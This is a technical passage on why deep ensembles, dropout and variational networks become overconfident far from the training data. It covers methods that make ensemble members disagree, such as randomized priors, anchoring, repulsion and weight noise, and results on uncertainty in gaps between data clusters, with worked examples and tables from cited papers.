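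Real networks also show the slow growth. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the length of its last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The network's error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its cross-entropy on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because it became more certain of its remaining mistakes. Training for longer to gain accuracy may therefore also make each ensemble member's logits steeper.

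The final direction also depends on the optimizer. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, momentum and random mini-batches led to the same direction, but Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one. They also cite follow-up work in which the final direction under AdaGrad, a relative of Adam, could depend on the starting point. The argument that ensemble members will agree is therefore weaker when they are trained with such optimizers.

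### What carries over to ReLU networks

Soudry and colleagues proved the maximum-margin result for ReLU networks only in the case where gradient descent trains a single layer, the loss goes to zero, and the hidden units eventually stop switching on or off on the training inputs. The output is then a linear function of the trained weights. Two networks with the same frozen layers would reach the same solution, but ensemble members have different random layers, so each maximizes the margin in its own set of features.

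Another paper titled *Position* (2026), on how to do machine-learning research, summarizes later work by Lyu and Li, who extended the result to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, the networks' margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. Ensemble members can still differ, because a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, as Soudry and colleagues point out. They expected gradient descent to be biased toward some of these solutions.

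Linear theory also does not account for hidden units that are off on all the training data. Suppose that training inputs lie between −4 and 4 on a line and that every member has learned the logit gap x there. Each member also has a hidden unit that switches on at x = 6 and adds c·max(0, x − 6) to the gap. This unit gets no gradient, so c keeps its random starting value, and the slope beyond 6 is 1 + c. In a member with c = −1.5, the gap beyond 6 is 9 − 0.5x, which falls as x grows and crosses zero at x = 18. In a linear model, the same data would fully determine the slope, since the inputs already cover the only direction. Weight decay again removes the difference between members, because it drives c to zero.

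Even if every unit in a deep network is active for some training inputs, a distant input can activate a combination of units that no training input did. The slope around that input is then a sum of contributions learned in different regions of the input space, and no training example constrains the total. Neither theorem determines how often these sums have the same sign in separately trained ensemble members.

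### Infinitely wide networks

More exact statements are possible for networks with very wide layers. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses a theory in which training barely changes each individual weight. The theory's main quantity, the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′), measures how much a small gradient step on input x′ changes the output at x. If the weights are suitably scaled, then as the layers become infinitely wide, this kernel becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

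After training on squared error, a member's function is then f(x) = μ(x) + γ(x), with

μ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

γ(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)

where X stands for all the training inputs, y for their targets, and f₀ for the network's random function before training. All members share μ. The second term, γ, is the part of the starting function that its own values at the training inputs do not predict. It is zero at every training input and differs between members elsewhere. This is the least-squares result again, with functions in place of weight vectors.

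For a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies both μ and γ by α. γ is Gaussian across members, so with two classes the ensemble's confidence along the ray through x tends to Φ(|μ(x)|/s(x)), where s(x) is the standard deviation of γ(x). The ratio |μ(x)|/s(x) is the same at every distance along the ray, and infinite width alone does not make all the members agree.

Kirsch reads the theory differently, writing that networks in this limit converge to the same function whatever their random initialization, so all disagreement vanishes. The formula of He and colleagues contradicts this. The kernel becomes identical across members, but f₀ remains random, and training removes only part of that randomness.

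He and colleagues also compared the spread with that of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a probability distribution directly on functions. A deep ensemble has the same average prediction as the Gaussian process based on the tangent kernel, but its variance is never larger. They therefore proposed adding a fixed random function to each member to supply the missing variance. All of this assumes squared error. With cross-entropy on separable data, the shared part would keep growing during training, as in logistic regression.

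### Wide networks that learn features

In practice, networks change their internal features during training, which the tangent-kernel limit rules out. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) scaled their networks so that they keep learning features at any width. This scaling also shrinks the network's output before training as the layers widen, so random differences in that initial output contribute less and less to disagreement between trained networks.

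They found that wide networks agreed on individual test inputs as well as on average loss. For a simple image task with five million training images, 128 channels were enough for the networks to agree throughout one pass over the data. ImageNet required about 512 channels for agreement over four passes, and a language model trained on Wikipedia text required a width of about 4,000. The variance due to random initialization fell in inverse proportion to width.

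If that law also held for the slopes along a ray, widening the networks would quickly remove an ensemble's uncertainty far from the data. Quadrupling the width would halve the slopes' standard deviation s and double the ratio |m|/s, where m is their mean. If the ratio started at 0.5, the limiting confidence would rise from 0.69 to 0.84 at four times the width, 0.977 at sixteen times, and more than 0.999999 at a hundred times.

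However, Vyas and colleagues tested inputs like those they trained on, and agreement on such inputs is weak evidence about agreement far from the data. The agreement also weakened on harder tasks and late in training. It weakened further when they repeated the training data many times, as is usual in training image classifiers. On the training set, the differences did not reach zero at any width they tried, though differences in test performance tended towards zero.

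Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature regression, in which a network has a fixed random hidden layer and learns only its output weights. They proved that when there are more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many such models is exactly the single model with infinitely many features. The variance among ensemble members at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. This difference can be small at an input far from the training data for reasons unrelated to how much data is nearby.

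Under one extra assumption, that the features behave like Gaussian random functions, they recovered the interpretation that users want. With D features and N training examples, the variance is then proportional to

r²(x) / (D − N − 1)

where r²(x) is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would report at x. Going from 200 to 2,000 features with 12 examples would cut the variance to less than a tenth, although the data would be no more informative than before. With actual ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed substantially in shape. Their theorem does not quite cover exact ReLU features, only arbitrarily close approximations of them, but an ensemble of 10,000 ReLU models was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide one.

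The theorem applies to averages of raw outputs such as logits, but deep ensembles average probabilities, so it does not imply that an ensemble must be as overconfident as one large network.

### Disagreement in larger models

Kirsch measured how disagreement between networks changes with their width. He trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, then repeated this with layers up to 128 times as wide. He used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST as the unfamiliar inputs.

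| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on the clothing pictures halved, while accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 98.7%. Detection still improved slightly. Disagreement on digits fell even faster, so the ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits rose from about 6 to about 12. A ranking score such as AUROC can improve while the average prediction on unfamiliar inputs becomes more certain. Someone comparing AUROCs would therefore miss the loss of disagreement, which would be noticeable with a fixed confidence threshold.

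Kirsch calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse, which is a strong term for these numbers. The mutual information on clothing did not fall between ×32 and ×128. It should have dropped to roughly a quarter if the variance had shrunk in inverse proportion to width, as it did for Vyas and colleagues. Kirsch notes that similar networks that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained on CIFAR-10 photographs became markedly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they grew, so the slight improvement on digits may not generalize.

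His explanation is that a wide network is a kind of ensemble, whose many internal parts average out before they reach the output. He demonstrated the averaging with explicit ensembles, taking 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and treating groups of them as single members, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement between them shrank, and detection of house-number images became slightly worse. Disagreement had to shrink because averages of more networks vary less, and the experiment does not prove that a single wide network works the same way.

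For more direct evidence, Kirsch trained ten masks over the weights of one wide digit network, rewarding them for differing from one another and for keeping the training loss low. The ten thinned networks had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width. So a single wide network can contain members that disagree, but Kirsch had to optimize the masks to find them, whereas dropout draws its masks at random. The extracted ensemble was also worse than the original wide network at detecting clothing by predictive entropy. Kirsch describes the overall evidence for his explanation as consistent but not conclusive.

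### Separate runs and dropout samples

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found large differences between separate runs of ordinary image classifiers, although the wide-network results suggest that ensemble members should become alike. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and compared separate runs with variations on a single run.

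Fort and colleagues counted the images on which two networks predicted different classes and adjusted for accuracy, since less accurate networks have more room to differ. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed more than networks sampled around one trained solution. Those samples included Monte Carlo dropout, random steps in weight space and two Gaussian approximations. In a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the dropout samples stayed near the run they came from. Weight vectors from different random starts were also almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence that the networks behave differently, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing its function.

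To test inputs from outside the training classes, they fed house-number images to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured the divergence between five samples of each kind. This divergence is proportional to mutual information.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments of one run | 0.153 |
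| Gaussian with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues give no figure for dropout in this comparison. In their other results, dropout behaves like the other single-run methods, which is consistent with the limits of sharing weights.

Fort and colleagues also separated the effects of the two sources of randomness in a deep ensemble, the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. Both produced different functions, but the starting weights had the larger effect. In least squares or logistic regression, the order of the data would make no lasting difference, because the solution gradient descent reaches depends only on the data and the part of the starting weights that training doesn't change. The loss of a deep network has many separate low regions, and small early differences can lead two runs to different ones.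 The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still explains the success of deep ensembles this way.

Separately trained networks are not fully independent. If two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes made unrelated mistakes, they would predict different classes on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues derived this upper limit as a function of accuracy. Their separately trained networks disagreed less often than the limit, so the networks shared some of their mistakes.

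These findings are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues, because Fort and colleagues trained networks of ordinary width for many passes through the same images, the setting in which Vyas and colleagues saw agreement weaken. The advantage of separate runs over single-run methods also grew on harder problems and with more powerful networks, as one would expect if harder tasks allow more varied solutions. Neither group scaled its inputs far out along rays. Separate runs can disagree more there than dropout masks can, but networks that differ in their ordinary predictions may still have outer slopes of the same sign.

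### Directions the training data never test

Exact Bayesian averaging and weight decay treat the untouched directions in opposite ways. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, proved that the Bayesian distribution of those weights is therefore unchanged by training, provided the prior treats them as independent of the other weights. Ordinary training with weight decay sets them to zero. The same holds for any direction in which all the training inputs have the same coordinate, and for convolutional layers when their inputs are treated as small patches of the image.

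In the two-feature example, suppose the data fix the first weight at 1 and the second weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The confidence of the Bayesian average tends to 0.84 along the ray through (1, 1) and to 0.63 along the ray through (1, 3). The confidence of a deep ensemble trained with weight decay tends to 1 along both rays.

The difference is clearer when a single feature grows. Suppose an ensemble classifies a digit with 99% confidence, and one corner pixel is then brightened far beyond its valid range. Members trained with weight decay give that pixel a weight of zero, so their confidence stays at 99%. In the Bayesian model, each sample gives the pixel a different random weight, whose effect grows with the brightness, so the samples can end up predicting different classes. Ensemble members trained without weight decay would also respond at random because,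 as Izmailov and colleagues note, the weights on such a pixel keep their initial values.

Random responses to features absent from the training data reduce accuracy when those features are harmless noise. Izmailov and colleagues approximated exact Bayesian inference with a slow but accurate sampling method and tested it on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, although it was more than five percentage points better on clean images. On MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, one Bayesian version did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. They attributed the robustness of deep ensembles to each member ignoring input directions absent from its training data, and linked the robustness of Monte Carlo dropout to its similar training.

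Ignoring directions in which the training inputs hardly vary therefore protects accuracy on mildly corrupted images, but it also removes a source of disagreement on distant ones. Izmailov and colleagues improved the accuracy of Bayesian networks with a prior that gives little variance to first-layer weights along these directions. The networks became competitive with deep ensembles, but they also lost most of the random response that could have made their predictions disagree far along these directions.

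## Training the members to disagree

Several methods change ensemble training so that members keep or acquire different slopes away from the data. Members that would all have predicted the same class there can then predict different ones.

### Randomized priors

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and colleagues build each member from two networks:

1. Draw a network with random weights and never train it. Its output, multiplied by a scale β, is the member's prior function.
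2. Make a noisy copy of the training data, by adding noise to the targets or by resampling the examples.
3. Train a second network so that its output plus the prior function fits this copy.
4. Use the sum of the two outputs as the member's prediction.

On the training inputs, the second network learns to compensate for the prior, so the members roughly agree. Elsewhere, the prior can still influence the sum. Weight decay cannot remove the prior because it acts only on the second network.

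Take the earlier problem with two training inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and train with squared error and slight weight decay. The second network cancels the prior's weight on the first feature, which leaves a total weight of about 1 there. On the second feature, which is always zero in the data, weight decay shrinks the second network's weight to zero and leaves the prior's weight βq. The slope of the logit gap along the ray through (1, 1) is therefore 1 + βq. Suppose that five members have q = 1.2, −0.7, 0.4, −1.5 and −0.3:

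| β | Slopes of the five members | Votes | Limiting confidence | Confidence of a very large ensemble | Chance that five random members agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6, 0.65, 1.2, 0.25, 0.85 | 5 to 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 2.2, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5, 0.7 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 4.6, −1.1, 2.2, −3.5, 0.1 | 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 13, −6, 5, −14, −2 | 2 to 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

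The last two columns assume that q follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A small prior leaves the vote unanimous, but a large one makes each vote almost a coin flip, so a very large ensemble almost fully cures the overconfidence. With five members, confidence cannot fall below 0.6, and the chance that all five agree is at least 1 in 16, however large β is.

The prior has this effect only where the second network can't learn from the data to cancel it. If the training inputs also varied in the second feature, the second network would learn a weight of about −βq on that feature, and all the sums would have the same slope. Cross-entropy training can also make the prior too small to matter, because it keeps increasing the shared slope. If the first weight were 6.9, the value logistic regression reached after 1,000 steps, all five members would agree again at β = 1. Weight decay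 helps here because it limits the shared slope without shrinking the prior.

Osband and colleagues proved that for linear models with Gaussian noise, their procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian distribution of the weights. They tested it on agents that must explore to find rewards. In one task, which involved swinging up a pole and balancing it on a cart, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive reward. These networks predicted future reward by regression, with no softmax, so the tests support the idea that raw outputs disagree in unfamiliar situations but provide no direct evidence about class probabilities.

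Ciosek and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate a random one on the training inputs and used the remaining error as a separate uncertainty score. They proved that this score does not fall below the uncertainty of a corresponding Bayesian method. If both networks use ReLUs, their slopes far from the data normally differ, so the error keeps growing along a ray away from the data. The error is not passed through a softmax, which would flatten it.

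### Anchored ensembles

Ordinary weight decay pulls every member's weights towards zero. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, pull each member towards its own random set of weights, called anchors. With N training examples, a member minimizes

average cross-entropy + (1/N) · Σ (θᵢ − aᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)

where θᵢ is a weight, aᵢ is its anchor, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of the distribution that supplies the anchor. A weight that has no effect on the training loss ends up at its anchor. In the two-feature example, the table for randomized priors therefore applies almost unchanged, with σ in place of β.

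Pearce and colleagues proved that, under a Gaussian approximation, weights the data never affect have exactly the spread across anchored members that Bayesian inference gives. Weights that the data constrain vary too little. If the data reduce a weight's Bayesian standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, its standard deviation across the members is only 0.25. This matters less far from the data, where the unconstrained weights can contribute most of the disagreement. But those weights should also make an anchored ensemble respond at random to harmless noise, as the Bayesian networks of Izmailov and colleagues did on corrupted images.

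For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, Pearce and colleagues counted how often the confidence was at least 90%:

| Networks | Accuracy | Training images | Digits | CIFAR photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, weight decay | 86.8% | 66% | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| Five, no weight decay | 89.0% | 73% | 10% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Five, weight decay | 87.8% | 63% | 7% | 12% | 14% |
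| Five, anchored | 88.0% | 63% | 4% | 7% | 0.6% |

The average of five probabilities can reach 0.9 only if each is at least 0.5, so all five members must favor the same class. On noise, anchored members very rarely agreed in this way. Members trained with weight decay agreed more often there than those trained without it, as one would expect if weight decay removes disagreement in unused directions. On photographs, however, the ensemble without weight decay was the most overconfident, perhaps because its larger weights made each member more certain. The anchored ensemble was one percentage point less accurate than that ensemble. It was also no better on the unfamiliar images closest to the training data, where 45% of its predictions were highly confident, compared with 43% for the ensemble with weight decay.

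### Repulsive ensembles

Randomized priors and anchors give each member a random target but let it train alone. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), D'Angelo and Fortuin train the members together and push them apart. At each step, member i moves by a small multiple of

∇ ln p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The first term improves the fit and penalizes large weights. The function k is close to 1 for members with nearly equal weights, so the second term moves member i away from its neighbors. D'Angelo and Fortuin showed that the ensemble converges to the Bayesian posterior over the weights as the number of members goes to infinity.

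Members with different weights can still compute the same function or predict the same class. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried a version that compares the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs. This pushes the functions apart only at inputs where the data already constrain them. Any effect on their slopes far from the data is indirect, and nothing in the update rewards disagreement about the class at α = 1,000.

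*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) also lists the options of repelling the members' internal features or their input gradients. In a ReLU network, the input gradient of a logit is a row of V, so repelling gradients directly pushes the members' slopes apart. But if the method computes the gradients at training inputs, it separates the slopes in the inner regions, and the slopes in the outer regions may be quite different.

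D'Angelo and Fortuin tested their simplest versions on two pairs of image datasets, using handwritten digits as the unfamiliar inputs for clothing and house numbers for CIFAR-10:

| | Ordinary ensemble | Repelled weights | Repelled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing: AUROC of entropy | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| Clothing: AUROC of disagreement | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| Clothing: accuracy | 91.1% | 91.2% | 91.3% |
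| CIFAR-10: AUROC of entropy | 0.843 | 0.838 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10: AUROC of disagreement | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 85.6% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Training the members' outputs to repel each other helped on images of clothing. On CIFAR-10, it improved detection by disagreement but clearly worsened detection by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which was the better score there. The average entropy on images of house numbers fell from 2.24 to 1.97 times its value on familiar images.

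### Larger weights

Weight decay shrinks weights that the data don't require to be large. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, encourage such weights to grow instead. While a member's training loss is below a chosen threshold, their method adds a term that increases the average of ln θᵢ² over the weights. When the loss rises above the threshold, the method trains the member only to fit the data. The weights that can grow most are therefore those that hardly affect predictions on the training data.

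The method failed when de Mathelin and colleagues applied it directly to softmax classifiers, which became overconfident on unfamiliar images. This can happen because of the vote-share limit. Larger weights reduce the limiting confidence only if they change some members' votes; otherwise they just raise each member's confidence toward 1 closer to the training data.

They then removed the softmax, trained with squared error, and measured uncertainty as the distance between the outputs and a vector with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The outputs generally grow without limit along a ray, so this score grows too, even if all members agree. This avoids the vote-share limit, but the method no longer gives class probabilities.

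They also ran a control with squared error but no reward for large weights. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Squared error | Squared error and large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, digits | 0.627 | 0.930 | 0.974 |
| Clothing, CIFAR-10 | 0.897 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.777 | 0.827 |

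On clothing images, most of the improvement came from squared error and the new score rather than from large weights. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 87.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, squared error hurt results on both house numbers and the similar photographs of CIFAR-100, and large weights made up for this only on house numbers.

In a follow-up that works with a softmax, *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023), the same group (De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues) starts from one trained network and adds random noise to its weights. They train the size of the noise for each weight to balance low average loss against high entropy of the weight distribution. The noise is symmetric around the trained weights, so it can increase or decrease slopes.

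For linear regression, the best noise variance for weight k is λ/aₖ², where aₖ² is the mean square of feature k in the training data and λ sets the strength of the entropy term. Suppose the first feature has a mean square of 1 and a trained weight of 1, while the second has a mean square of 0.0001 and a trained weight of 0. With λ = 0.01, the noise has standard deviations of 0.1 and 10. If we treat the output as a logit gap with Gaussian noise, the confidence tends to about 0.54 on the ray through (1, 1), but to 1 on the ray through (1, 0) because the data constrain the (1, 0) direction well.

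The classification plots by De Mathelin and colleagues show the same weakness. On two interlocking half-moons of points, the method raised uncertainty in areas where an ordinary ensemble and dropout were certain, but did not fully raise it behind each class. They attribute this shortfall to the flattening effect of the sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax.

One experiment compared methods on eight regression datasets. The networks were trained on the middle half of each dataset along its main direction of variation, and the variance of their predictions was used to detect points in the outer quarters. The average AUROC was 0.759 for an ordinary ensemble, 0.758 for an anchored one and 0.776 for a repulsive one. Five networks with weight noise aligned with the main directions of variation in each layer reached 0.927. The weight-noise method was also among the best three in every configuration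 of an image-classification benchmark with more than thirty competitors.

### Assigning classes to members

None of these methods controls which classes the members predict. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose a conflictual loss to control this. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when there are no data, which requires a suitable prior or training penalty. As Grefsrud and colleagues describe it, the loss contains a term that acts like fake data and biases an equal number of members towards each class.

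With no real data, the votes would then split evenly and the confidence would be 1/C, the value required for a full cure. Whether the votes stay split along a ray depends on how the networks learn their preferences. Suppose that two members have the same logit-gap slope of 0.5 but biases of 3 and −3. At α = 1 their gaps are 3.5 and −2.5, and the averaged confidence is 0.52. At α = 20 the gaps are 13 and 7, and the averaged confidence rises to 0.9995. A preference therefore affects the confidence in the limit only if it changes the outer slopes.

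Fellaji and colleagues developed the conflictual loss because mutual information on test data shrank as their models grew, for both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They expected the opposite, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. The loss restored the expected trend without reducing accuracy, calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. However, Grefsrud and colleagues included it in their 2025 synthetic tests and found that none of the deep-learning methods they tested consistently reflected missing data.

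### The cost on familiar data

Training the members to disagree can make an ensemble worse at classification. Abe (2023) examined nearly 600 classifier ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. Encouraging diverse predictions helps ensembles of small models, but it often harmed ensembles of large networks, while discouraging diversity was often harmless. Abe suggests combining more powerful members instead, even if they are less diverse.

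That is good advice for familiar inputs, where large networks are usually right and a dissenting member is usually wrong. If one of five members confidently contradicts a correct majority, the cross-entropy rises from about 0 to 0.22. Far from the data, there is no such reason to expect the majority to be right. Suppose that two labels are equally likely there and every member has a logit gap of size 50. A unanimous ensemble then has an average loss of 25, and a single dissenter among the five reduces it to 0.92. Disagreement that raises the loss on familiar data can therefore still greatly reduce it on distant data.

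It is hard to make the members disagree only where disagreement helps. On familiar regression data, the full weight noise used by de Mathelin and colleagues made prediction intervals more than 50 times as wide as an ordinary ensemble's. When they limited the noise at prediction time, the widths returned nearly to normal. They recommend two passes, one with the full noise to detect unfamiliar inputs and another with limited noise to make predictions for the rest.

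Engineers usually choose the strength of a diversity term by its loss on held-out data. De Mathelin and colleagues object that this leads to too little diversity, because the held-out data come from the training distribution. Labels from outside the training distribution can also mislead. In one of their tests, networks counted vehicles in traffic-camera images, and by late afternoon raindrops on the lens hid many of the cars. An ordinary ensemble stayed confident and almost matched the human annotator, who had counted only the visible cars. The network with weight noise became very uncertain and would probably have scored worse, although nobody could tell from those images how many cars were there.

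## Uncertainty in the gap between clusters of training data

A good method should also give high uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of training points. Deep ensembles often do, but Monte Carlo dropout's predictions are usually about as confident there as near the data. A theorem shows that no training procedure can change this for dropout networks with one hidden layer.

A method's behavior along a ray doesn't determine its behavior in a gap. The data constrain the network only at the near end of a ray, and the logits can grow without limit. A gap is finite and has data at both ends, so the softmax need not saturate there. Two ensemble members could have the same slopes in every outer region and still give different outputs inside the gap.

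A classifier's uncertainty in the gap also depends on whether the two clusters belong to the same class. If they don't, every member's probability must cross 50% somewhere between them, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. If they do, all the members can stay confident the whole way across. Most experiments on gaps use regression, where the spread of the predictions is easy to compare between methods.

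### Why the weights must vary together

Much of the theory concerns mean-field variational inference, a close relative of Monte Carlo dropout. The exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data, is too complicated to compute for most networks. Variational inference picks the closest match from a simpler family of distributions, and the mean-field version uses a family in which every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. Training adjusts the means and variances to maximize

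Σ E[ln p(yₙ | xₙ, weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

where q is the approximate distribution, E is the average over weights drawn from it, and the sum runs over the training examples. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani's interpretation of dropout has the same structure, with independent random masks in place of independent Gaussians.

Independence causes trouble in a gap. Suppose the data are y = 0 at x = −1 and y = 1 at x = 1, and the network is a single unit, y = w·max(0, x − k), which bends at k. It fits both points with a bend at −1 and w = 0.5, with a bend at 0 and w = 1, or with a bend at 0.5 and w = 2. The table gives the standard deviation of the predictions for these three matched pairs, and for the same values of k and w combined at random:

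| | x = −1 | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Random combinations | 0 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.58 |

The matched pairs disagree in the gap and agree at the data. A deep ensemble can behave like this because each member learns its own w and k together. The random combinations disagree more at the training point x = 1 than anywhere in the gap. An approximation that treats the weights as independent can avoid this only by reducing their variances, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

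Foong, Li and colleagues gave a two-unit version of this argument in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They added that mean-field inference tends to switch off hidden units in practice, because a network with fewer active units needs fewer near-zero variances to fit the data.

### Datasets with the middle removed

Foong and colleagues first tested the effect on noisy points from a sine wave, grouped into two clusters, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Their reference was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that can closely approximate the exact posterior. Its error bars widened between the clusters, whereas the mean-field error bars were about as wide there as at the data. Error bars also widened in the gap for two approximations that allow correlated weights, a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix and a linearized Laplace approximation.

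They then built a harder version of a standard regression benchmark. The usual version picks test points at random, so the test points resemble the training points. For each input feature in turn, Foong and colleagues sorted the examples by that feature, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On seven of the nine datasets this changed the scores fairly little. On the other two, energy and naval, some methods failed badly. The scores below are average log-likelihoods for tanh networks with one hidden layer, and higher is better:

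| | Energy, random | Energy, middle | Naval, random | Naval, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance Gaussian | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Linearized Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

For a Gaussian prediction, a score of −385 corresponds to an error of about 28 predicted standard deviations. Mean-field inference was no safer than a single network in these gaps, although it did better on the random test points. The two worst scores on the energy dataset are uncertain, with standard errors of about 60, but the difference between the methods on the naval dataset is far too large to be noise. Foong and colleagues did not include deep ensembles or dropout in this comparison.

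### Two theorems for one hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in a follow-up, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, that training cannot fix the problem in shallow networks. Let f(x) be the random output of a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer.

- For mean-field Gaussian weights, take a point r on the segment between p and q. Suppose either that the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are, or that the segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at right angles and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. Then Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q).
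- For Monte Carlo dropout that leaves the inputs alone, Var f(x) is a convex function of x. On any segment, the variance is therefore at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

The dropout proof is short. The first layer is fixed, so the input aᵢ(x) to hidden unit i is an affine function of x. Each output weight wᵢ varies independently because each unit has its own mask, so the variances add up:

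Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

where b is the output bias. The square of a ReLU is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, which is convex, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, and the argument would fail.

Mean-field inference also randomizes the first layer, which adds a second part to the variance:

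Σ E[wᵢ]² · Var(max(0, aᵢ(x)))

These terms are not convex, but on the lines that the theorem covers, the variance of aᵢ is symmetric about the point nearest the origin or the plane. Foong and colleagues used this to show that each unit's variance rises steadily towards one end of the line and is at least as high on that side as at the mirror-image point on the other. Each unit's variance at r is therefore no higher than its variance at one of the two ends, p or q. The bound is a sum rather than a maximum because the variance at p may limit some units and the variance at q others. If the variances at p and q are equal, the standard deviation between them can be at most 1.41 times as large.

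### A convex variance in one dimension

Take a network with two hidden units, max(0, x + 2) and max(0, 2 − x), an output weight of 2 on each, and a dropout rate of 0.5. Each output weight is then 0 or 2 with equal probability, which gives it a variance of 1. The variance of the output is

V(x) = max(0, x + 2)² + max(0, 2 − x)²

Suppose the training data lie between −2 and −1 and between 1 and 2:

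| x | 0 | ±1 | ±2 | ±4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 8 | 10 | 16 | 36 |

The variance is lowest in the middle of the gap and grows outside the clusters, as it usually does along a ray. Adding a unit whose kink lies inside the gap doesn't help. The unit max(0, x + 0.5), with the same weight and dropout rate, adds 0.25 to the variance at x = 0 but 2.25 at x = 1. More generally, a ReLU unit's output at the midpoint is at most the average of its outputs at the two edges, so no unit can make the variance at the midpoint higher than at both edges.

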